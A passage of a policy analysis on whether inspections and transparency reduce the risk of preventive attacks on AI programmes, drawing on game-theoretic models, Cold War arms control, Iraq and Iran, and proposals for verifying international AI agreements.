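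### When the fear is of a secret programme

A power shift is easier to prevent if it depends on a decision that a rival can see. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, pointed out that most large and rapid shifts result from military investment, which a government chooses, rather than from economic growth. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive attack deters it without a war. If it is hard to detect, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

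In this account, openness therefore corrects mistakes and also lets a state make a promise that others can enforce, because they would see a violation in time to punish it. For this to work, both sides must know which act would bring punishment.

A secret military project to train a powerful model could be such an act. But most AI progress comes from companies that sell to the public, so it resembles economic growth. Without agreed limits on development, complete openness would reveal a lot of activity but no violations. It might not calm fears about commercial work either. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as part of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. The mixing of civilian and military uses, the subject of Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), makes it even harder to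 define a forbidden act.

Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States attacked largely to end weapons programmes that investigators later established Iraq had suspended by 1996. In a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake accepted much of the model, including the claim that a mistaken preventive war becomes more likely when war looks cheap and effective and the attacker is unsure what its target is doing. But he argued that by 2002 everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons, and that the administration also failed to estimate what governing the country would cost after the war.

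Lake's objection implies that openness has limits, since leaders who are already certain may explain away whatever inspectors report. He also asked why Saddam Hussein, if he had no active programme, did not do everything he could to prove it as war approached. Lake thought Saddam wanted to keep Iran and potential rebels at home guessing.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how new information could prevent a strike or cause one. State A suspects that State B has a secret AI programme, which would shift power in B's favour by an amount worth 0.4 of everything the two dispute. A strike would certainly stop the programme, but A would lose 0.1 of that total by striking. A therefore expects to gain from a strike if it thinks the programme is more than 25% likely to exist, because 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

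Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B has a programme. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is more than it would lose by striking, so A attacks. Now suppose that B first admits inspectors, who would find a real programme 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm, and they find nothing. Before the inspection, the probability that B had a programme and the inspectors would miss it was 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the probability that B had no programme was 0.7. A's suspicion therefore falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.82, or about 15%. Its expected loss from waiting is now about 0.06, which is less than it would lose by striking, so A does not attack.

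Before the inspection began, there was an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that the inspectors would find a programme and A would then strike. That is much lower than the risk without an inspection, when an attack was certain. An inspection also means that every strike would hit a real programme, whereas without one, seven in ten strikes at this level of suspicion would hit a country that had no programme.

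If A's initial suspicion is only 20%, its expected loss is 0.08 and it does not plan to attack. The same inspection then raises the chance of a strike from zero to 12%. Openness therefore helps when a government is close to attacking, but it can do harm when the government would otherwise have waited.

Informal contact carries less information. Suppose A's scientists know some of B's, who offer reassurance 80% of the time if B has a secret programme and 95% of the time if it does not. If there is a programme, B's scientists may not be lying, because they may not know about it. Since A would probably hear the same thing either way, reassurance lowers its suspicion only from 30% to about 27%, and A still strikes.

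| Initial suspicion | Source of information | Result | Chance of this result | Suspicion afterwards | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | | | 30% | Yes |
| 30% | Inspection | Nothing found | 82% | 15% | No |
| 30% | Inspection | Programme found | 18% | 100% | Yes |
| 30% | Informal contact | Reassurance | 90.5% | 27% | Yes |
| 30% | Informal contact | No reassurance | 9.5% | 63% | Yes |
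| 20% | None | | | 20% | No |
| 20% | Inspection | Nothing found | 88% | 9% | No |
| 20% | Inspection | Programme found | 12% | 100% | Yes |
| 20% | Informal contact | Reassurance | 92% | 17% | No |
| 20% | Informal contact | No reassurance | 8% | 50% | Yes |

Reassurance from the scientists would prevent a strike only if A's suspicion began between 25% and about 28%. A clean inspection would prevent one if it began between 25% and about 45%. Above that level, A would still strike, because it would suspect that the inspectors had missed something. Relying on contacts is also dangerous because, as the last row of the table shows, A's suspicion jumps from 20% to 50% when scientists who normally offer reassurance fail to do so. Half of the strikes that followed would hit a country with no programme.

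The example leaves out several things that matter in practice, most importantly bargaining. After a find, A could demand that B dismantle the programme, and the inspectors could check that B had done so. Fearon's reasoning implies that both sides should prefer this to a strike. If half of all finds ended in such a deal, the 18% chance of an attack would fall to 9%. A would strike only if B refused, or if A expected B to start again later.

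The example also leaves out B's decisions. It fixes in advance whether B has a programme, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's account the prospect of being caught would discourage B from starting one. B might also refuse to admit inspectors, and A would then have to guess why.

Finally, A updates its beliefs perfectly, but real leaders do not. Schub argues in *Are You Certain* that certainty about an opponent promotes peace only when the evidence justifies it. Leaders often think their information is more precise than it is, especially if they have no combat experience or if officials who conduct diplomacy take no part in the estimates. An overconfident leader might strike after an ambiguous finding that warranted a second visit.

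### What an inspection gives away

The example also assumes that inspectors learn only whether a programme exists. If they also learn how B protects its data centres, and this halves the cost of a strike to 0.05, A does better by striking whenever its suspicion is above 12.5%. The clean inspection that lowered suspicion to 15% then no longer prevents a strike, because B's cooperation has also made it an easier target.

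Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. As in the example above, monitors can miss a programme but never raise a false alarm. The monitoring state can respond with an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or its own military build-up. The model treats all of these as costly conflict, so it can show when a deal will fail but not whether a strike or an arms race will follow.

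A deal must first make cheating unattractive. If the monitoring state relies on its own satellites and spies, Coe and Vaynman's condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what a cheater expects to lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict, and the monitoring state can use it to reward compliance. The cheater loses that reward if its effort succeeds and becomes obvious, which has probability λ, or if the effort has not yet succeeded but monitors detect it, which has probability τ(1 − λ). The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. W is the value of facing a conflict newly armed, V is what the cheater would get under punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. δ again discounts the future. Better monitoring (a higher τ) makes the condition easier to meet.

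If satellites and spies cannot monitor the arming state well enough, it has to open itself to inspection. It needs assurance that its rival will not use the information to attack or to gain an advantage in an arms race. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections gave the monitoring state no military advantage, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Even a state that could quickly build a decisive weapon could accept enough monitoring to expose any attempt at once. By this reasoning, mistrust alone does not prevent arms control, because a state can overcome mistrust if it can safely accept inspections. The result depends on an inspection regime that could in principle detect all cheating, and it is not obvious that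 one exists for AI.

The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, because inspectors then have to look in more places and more closely. It is also worse when the same buildings hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling the bombs. Production requires a few large plants, whereas assembly could be done quickly at many military bases. AI has features of both cases. Large data centres are easy to spot, but an improved training method may be a few pages of code, and a single data centre can hold a company's trade secrets beside military work.

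The trade-off suggests another answer to Lake's puzzle about Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have shown how his guards protected him. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also managed his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

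Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind, which supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation, though Saddam may also have wanted to deter Iran. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of guilt. China is far stronger than Iraq was, but as Lonergan observed, Beijing also considers how AI affects the security of the Communist Party's rule. It could therefore refuse an inspection even if it had no dangerous model to hide.

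States may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have exposed its low stocks of war material, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Similarly, a government that is behind in AI might prefer its rival to overestimate it.

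Careful design can reduce the trade-off. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman also suggest an outside monitor who would report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to be impartial and keep their secrets. In a later work, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman uses domestic politics, including changes of leader, to explain why some rivals accept intrusive verification and others settle for very little, according to New Books Network's summary.

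### Does openness calm a race?

Mathematical models of technology races offer a warning about openness, though they deal with accidents and not with attacks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, imagine two states competing to build a dangerous technology such as powerful AI. Each starts with a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The winner uses the technology and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The first state's chance of winning is

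e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how much a small lead matters. If m is close to zero, luck decides the winner. If m is very large, the state with the better performance almost always wins.

Letting both states see each other's capabilities can make them more careful or less. They compete less and can be more careful if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut corners to get ahead if they learn that they are close. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in that model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy if the rivals are hostile enough.

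If both sides' capabilities are public, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead in capability divided by the rivals' hostility, up to a maximum of 1. Hostility measures how bad it is to lose the race, and a hostility of 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster. At that level of hostility, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster.

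Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge becomes safer than secrecy when luck matters more. In the case they plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Their historical examples, which illustrate the model but don't test it, show both public knowledge and secrecy speeding up a race. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the Americans that they were in a close race, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme that he had given little priority. In the same years, American officials greatly overestimated the secret Soviet missile force and rushed to build their own. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

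None of this applies directly to strikes, because Emery-Xu and colleagues separate the disasters in their model from the danger that a rival will attack to prevent a power shift. Openness may even affect the two dangers in opposite ways. In the race model, news that one state is far ahead reduces the risk of an accident because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, but in Fearon's model the same news could give the state that is behind a reason to attack.

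RAND's game-theoretic model does include attacks. In the simplest version, sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so seeing the other's choice would make no difference, and only a change in the payoffs would help.

### Hide the facilities or open them?

A government that fears an attack on its AI programme has reasons both to hide the programme and to reveal it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three strategies for preventing such attacks. A state can protect its facilities by hardening, concealing or duplicating them, or even by destroying an enemy's weapons first. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can reassure its rival by doing joint research, by being more transparent or, in an extreme case, by deliberately leaving its AI facilities exposed to attack.

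Mueller expects governments to combine the three but warns that parts of them conflict. "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure," he writes. Sharing technology and developing it in the open may make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. Reassurance is also slow, because foreign observers tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and a country racing hard to win will struggle to seem harmless.

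The conflict between openness and concealment is sharpest in "Resilient Equilibrium", which Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would be open about its posture. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but sees them as a basis for further confidence-building measures. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, avoid falling decisively behind, and make its own AI industry hard to destroy, including by hiding and dispersing parts of it.

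If China followed the same advice, it would hide some of what the United States most needed to see. Mazarr believes the plan could still work because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so neither side would face a single moment when it must act. If progress came in a sudden jump, hidden facilities would be much more alarming.

The two governments could reduce the conflict by disclosing the purpose and rough size of their programmes while keeping secret any details that would help an attacker, such as weak points in the power supply. That would reassure a rival about the facilities it already knew of. To show that there were no others, a government would have to list every site, and the list would also identify targets for an attacker. If it left out its emergency sites, a rival that discovered one could easily mistake it for the secret programme it had feared.

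Mueller's advice offers a partial solution. Many measures that help an AI industry recover from an attack threaten nobody, and spare capacity is useful even if rivals know about it. If a country has so many data centres that destroying several would barely slow it down, it can let a rival count them with little risk. But a government or company that believes it is in a close race will be reluctant to pay for the duplication.

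## Did formal monitoring reduce the fear of attack between earlier rivals?

Monitoring corrected several exaggerated fears that the United States and the Soviet Union had of each other, but it did not protect Iraq or Iran from attack. Enemies attacked Iraq in 1981 and 2003 and Iran in 2025, even though international inspectors had recently visited the suspect sites and were right about most of what they saw. Inspectors can count missiles or weigh uranium, but they cannot tell a worried government what its rival will do with them in five years.

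### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October, American officials feared a "missile gap". According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws on the memoir of former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. Several hundred could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages".

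American U-2 spy planes photographed too little of the Soviet Union to show how many missile launchers it had, and the flights over Soviet territory ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, an American Corona satellite returned its first film from orbit, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the Soviets had. Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviet government was not bent on conquest, because otherwise it would not have passed up its only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. That conclusion was a little too strong, because the first Soviet missiles were so clumsy and expensive that Moscow had good reason to wait for a better model.

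The new intelligence also made an American attack look easier. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a small surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear force. President Kennedy did not adopt the idea, but it was thinkable only because the Soviet force was small and the Americans knew roughly where it was.

The Soviets did not find their exposure reassuring either. On 21 October the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that Washington knew it was far ahead. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and according to the essay, Moscow took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. The essay links the speech to the Soviet test on 30 October of the largest bomb ever exploded, and more tentatively to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The link to the bomb test is doubtful, because Khrushchev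 had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. The link to Cuba is more plausible, because one motive for putting missiles there was to make up for the weakness the Americans had revealed.

No agreement governed any of this until 1972, when the two countries promised not to interfere with the satellites and other national technical means each used to check the first limits on strategic weapons. By then both had enough missiles in silos and submarines for some to survive an attack, so neither lost much by letting the other count them.

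### Able Archer and the Stockholm Document

Soviet leaders could use satellites to count launchers, but not to learn whether NATO intended to attack. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming nuclear strike, such as lights burning late in government ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

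In November 1983 NATO headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. During the exercise the Soviet military put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

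Historians disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, concluded in a 1990 report, kept secret until 2015, that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. Nate Jones, who spent years getting documents on the exercise released, thinks the Soviet fear was real. Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Soviet allies, argued in 2020 that Soviet-bloc officers recognised the exercise as routine and that their leaders never expected an attack. The CIA had taken a similar view in 1984. The Soviet leadership's records could settle the question, but most remain closed.

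Even if the calmer reading is right, American commanders had little idea how the exercise looked from Moscow. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for US air forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against matching it. The advisory board praised this advice but attributed it to instinct, because nobody had warned him that the Soviets might be afraid.

Three years later 35 states, including both superpowers, adopted the Stockholm Document, which required them to give 42 days' notice of military exercises in Europe involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The host also had to invite observers if at least 17,000 troops took part. Earlier rules, from 1975, had set the threshold for notice at 25,000 troops and let the host decide whether to invite observers. Under the new rules, a state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The host could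 not refuse, and the inspectors had to be on the ground within 36 hours. American officers made the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987.

These rules dealt with the fear of an invasion disguised as an exercise, a reasonable fear because Soviet-led manoeuvres had preceded the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. They would not have helped with Able Archer, which moved few troops. Washington and Moscow filled part of that gap by agreeing in 1988 to announce long-range missile launches and in 1989 to announce major bomber exercises.

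Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway announced the launch of a research rocket, but the warning never reached the Russian radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear command briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea. The US-Chinese incident channel for AI could fail in the same way.

### The INF Treaty and New START

The Stockholm Document did not restrict the size of any army, but the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the 2010 New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) combined monitoring with limits on weapons.

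| | Stockholm Document | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on weapons | None | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers |
| What states disclosed | Large exercises, 42 days ahead | Numbers and locations of the banned missiles | Numbers, locations and movements of strategic weapons |
| Inspections | Up to three a year on a state's territory | Up to 20 a year at short notice at first, plus permanent monitors at one factory in each country | Up to 18 a year by each side |
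| What became of the inspections | Continued under later agreements | Ended on schedule in 2001 | Stopped in 2020 and never resumed |

Soviet leaders feared that Pershing II missiles could destroy their command centres before they could respond, and Western Europeans feared the Soviet SS-20. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors watching. The fear subsided mainly because the missiles were gone, but each government needed the inspections to believe that the other had destroyed its missiles.

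The treaty's later history shows that disputes are harder to settle without inspectors. In 2014, 13 years after the inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and in January 2019 showed foreign officers what it said was the missile's container. The United States did not attend, arguing that a display could not reveal how far the missile flew, and left the treaty that August.

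New START inspectors checked how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone, which satellites cannot see. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* describes how the two sides also exchanged a large amount of data, so inspectors could compare what they saw with what the host had declared. Both countries announced that they had met the treaty's limits by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspectors had made 328 visits when the pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

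The war in Ukraine kept inspectors from returning. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty while promising to respect its limits. Ukrainian drones had recently struck a base for Russian strategic bombers. Putin accused the West of helping with such attacks and considered it absurd for the West to then ask to inspect the same kind of site. He had other reasons to put pressure on Washington, but his complaint clearly illustrates the transparency-security trade-off.

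American knowledge of the Russian force then became less precise. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US government report that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. A few extra warheads would not have changed the balance between the two countries, but inspectors could no longer test the suspicion by opening up some missiles, as they could have a few years earlier.

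New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but without verification. Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. A few days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Such promises are hard to trust without checks. For example, the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme under a treaty that provided for no routine inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if Washington began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

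No treaty has replaced it. The Trump administration wants a broader agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), points out that the formal dialogue on nuclear matters the three countries have held with Britain and France since 2010 has produced no tangible results on disarmament.

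### Osirak and the invasion of Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors had visited in January and accounted for all the fuel.

A correct count of the fuel did not ease the Israeli government's worry about what Iraq would do once the reactor could produce plutonium. Israel also wanted to strike before the reactor started, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material. Inspectors could have kept visiting, but Israel doubted that they would detect a diversion in time or that anyone would act if they did.

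Iraq responded to the attack with a secret programme to enrich uranium, which employed thousands of people, compared with hundreds in the earlier effort. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the attack made Iraq commit to an effort that had been drifting. Some of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at the same complex that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The agency learned how much it had missed only after the 1991 Gulf War.

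This failure damaged the inspectors' credibility 12 years later, when they were right. UN teams returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited about 400 sites in less than four months. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but they did find missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed, which Iraq began to destroy under their supervision. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and cited the agency's record of missing what Iraq was doing. The invasion began on 20 March, and American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

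If inspectors have missed things before, they need to find nothing many times before a suspicious government is reassured, and the Bush administration was not willing to wait. More time might not have helped, because some of its members wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever weapons he had.

### Iran from June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme when outsiders knew a great deal about its most dangerous part. The IAEA regularly inspected the sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan (UN News, 2025). The agency says its inspectors checked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% only a few days before the bombing began on 13 June. It estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of this material, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched a little further, although the agency had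 no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Kayhan Life, *Checking Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Is Long Overdue, IAEA Report Says*).

The agency knew much less about the rest of the programme. In February 2021 Iran had stopped giving inspectors access to undeclared locations and to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel's attack made the visit impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on 22 June.

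The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified the attack by saying that Iran could otherwise build a nuclear weapon "in a very short time", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. Monitoring had worked fairly well at the declared plants, and its findings were alarming. The inspectors' figures supported the part of his claim that concerned nuclear material, but they could not show whether Iran's leaders would decide to build a bomb, and Israel was unwilling to risk that they would.

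Iran accused the IAEA of helping its enemies. A foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the board's finding had served as a pretext for the attack, according to the Jerusalem Post. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public, but an operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. An earlier, smaller dispute shows that Iran was already nervous. In May two inspectors left Fordow with pages describing part of its interior. The agency called this an oversight, returned the pages and said they did not endanger the plant's security, but Iran barred both inspectors, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

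The bombing severely damaged the monitoring as well as the plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. In September Iran and the agency agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. In February 2026 Iran said that continuing threats made normal inspections incompatible with its security. That month the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, was advising on verification at indirect US-Iranian talks. The United States and Israel attacked again two days after the second session.

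By November the two sides had settled into what Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, calls a frozen war of rival blockades. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the agency's inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Before the first attack the IAEA could track Iran's uranium enriched to 60% almost to the kilogram, but since then it has been unable to say how much is left or where it is.

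### India and Pakistan's lists

In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. On 31 December 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January since 1992 they have exchanged lists giving the latitude and longitude of each one. The exchange in January 2026 was the thirty-fifth in a row.

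The lists are secret and nobody verifies them. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Leaving a site off makes it easier for the rival to claim that it attacked the site by mistake. The coordinates could also help an attacker, but both sides can get satellite pictures, and a list of locations reveals much less than a tour of the buildings.

The two armies have fought several times since then, most recently in May 2025, when India struck Pakistani air bases. Neither has attacked the other's nuclear facilities. The agreement may be part of the reason, but fear of nuclear retaliation and of fallout drifting back across the border would have discouraged such an attack anyway. The agreement's clearest achievement is that officials have kept up the exchange even in years when the two governments were barely speaking. The United States and China could copy it for large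 data centres without letting anyone inside, and most of these sites are already visible from orbit.

### Wider tests

The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, in which neither side wanted war. Four led to war anyway. According to *Too Much Information*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their 1999 article, they found that openness often made crises worse, though its effect was unclear in the case of the First World War.

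Their explanation is that an open society produces too much noise. Before the 1967 war, Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser could follow Israel's politics in the press, which emphasized the most belligerent politicians and public disagreement over how to respond. He could find support there for whatever he already believed, and concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis. In 1898, British and French newspapers played up threats during a dispute over the Upper Nile while the two governments sought a way out through secret diplomacy.

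Finel and Lord studied only seven crises, and the openness in those crises came mostly from newspapers and parliaments, which produce much more noise than an inspector counting warheads. Their finding applies more directly to what China can learn about American AI from speeches about winning the race and companies' predictions about their own products than to formal monitoring.

In *Promoting Peace with Information*, Lindley (2006) examined agreed forms of openness in early nineteenth-century diplomacy and in four UN peacekeeping missions. At the Congress of Vienna, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty on 3 January 1815 to resist Russian and Prussian claims in Poland and Saxony. The British negotiator, Lord Castlereagh, revealed it to the Russian tsar the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. The disclosure helped to end the crisis because it conveyed a credible threat.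 Lindley also found that openness raised the odds of war at other points in this diplomacy.

The peacekeeping missions had mixed results. In Cambodia, some voters feared that the pencils in polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices to satellites. UN radio broadcasts calmed such rumours, and turnout reached 90%. On Cyprus, the rules allowed each side to repair its fortifications along the buffer zone but not to strengthen them. Each side often suspected the other of strengthening fortifications when it might only have been repairing them, and several incidents suggested that UN reports could not reassure people that suspicious. On the Golan Heights, where UN observers had monitored limits on Israeli and Syrian forces since 1974, the inspections were too weak in practice to check the limits properly. The two armies also already knew so much about each other that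 the observers could add little.

Lindley concludes that openness works best where people know little to begin with and are not too biased to believe what they learn. AI meets the first condition better than the second. Each government knows little about the other's most advanced work, so monitors would have plenty to tell them. But a data centre, like a half-repaired wall on Cyprus, can be interpreted in conflicting ways.

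### Who accepts monitoring?

Comparing monitored rivals with unmonitored ones can mislead, because governments tend to accept monitoring when relations are already improving. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for mutual aerial photography in 1955 as spying, and it resisted inspections on its territory for three decades. It accepted them in 1986 and 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and decided that he needed a calmer relationship with the West. In 1986 he also let private American scientists place seismic instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site. Fear of war in Europe would probably have fallen in those years even without the Stockholm Document, though perhaps more slowly. Under New START, by contrast, relations collapsed and the inspections stopped when they would have been most useful.

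In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom identified a similar problem in judging treaties. Governments tend to sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. A good record of compliance may therefore be weak evidence that a treaty changed anyone's behaviour.

The cases of Iraq and Iran have the opposite bias. Inspectors focus on states that others already suspect, so closely monitored states would suffer more attacks than others even if every inspection reduced the danger.

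The missile gap case avoids the first of these biases, because American satellites could photograph the Soviet Union without Khrushchev's permission, and the results changed American estimates in the middle of a crisis. It is therefore some of the best evidence that information can correct an exaggerated fear, but weaker evidence that agreed monitoring can, since a hostile government might never have agreed to it.

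Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked. The superpowers were nuclear-armed and had avoided attacking each other for decades before they allowed inspections. China and the United States have nuclear weapons, like the superpowers, so the attacks on Iraq and Iran are a weaker guide to what either might do.

Sabotage is a closer parallel, and inspectors did not prevent it in Iran. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz while the plant was under IAEA monitoring. Outside analysts then used the agency's regular reports on how many centrifuges were installed and running to help estimate the damage, and the saboteurs could have done the same.

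## How could military and civilian AI programmes be monitored?

A state could find most of a rival's large AI data centres today without the rival's help, but it could not tell what the chips inside them were computing. To learn that, it would need inspectors, staff willing to talk, or monitoring devices that engineers have designed but not finished. No proposed method would reliably show that a rival had put new AI software into an existing missile or drone.

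Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size without testing it for dangerous abilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such a rule into several tasks. Each government declares its large computing jobs, and monitors check that the declarations are true and that the models have the required properties. The monitors must also establish that the known data centres ran no undeclared large jobs and that there are no hidden data centres.

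Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of evidence for these tasks: security features built into AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could expose a violation by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Satellite images and public records would supplement them.

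### Finding the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. With so few suppliers, monitors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. China also makes AI chips in its own factories, so tracking those would require Beijing's cooperation.

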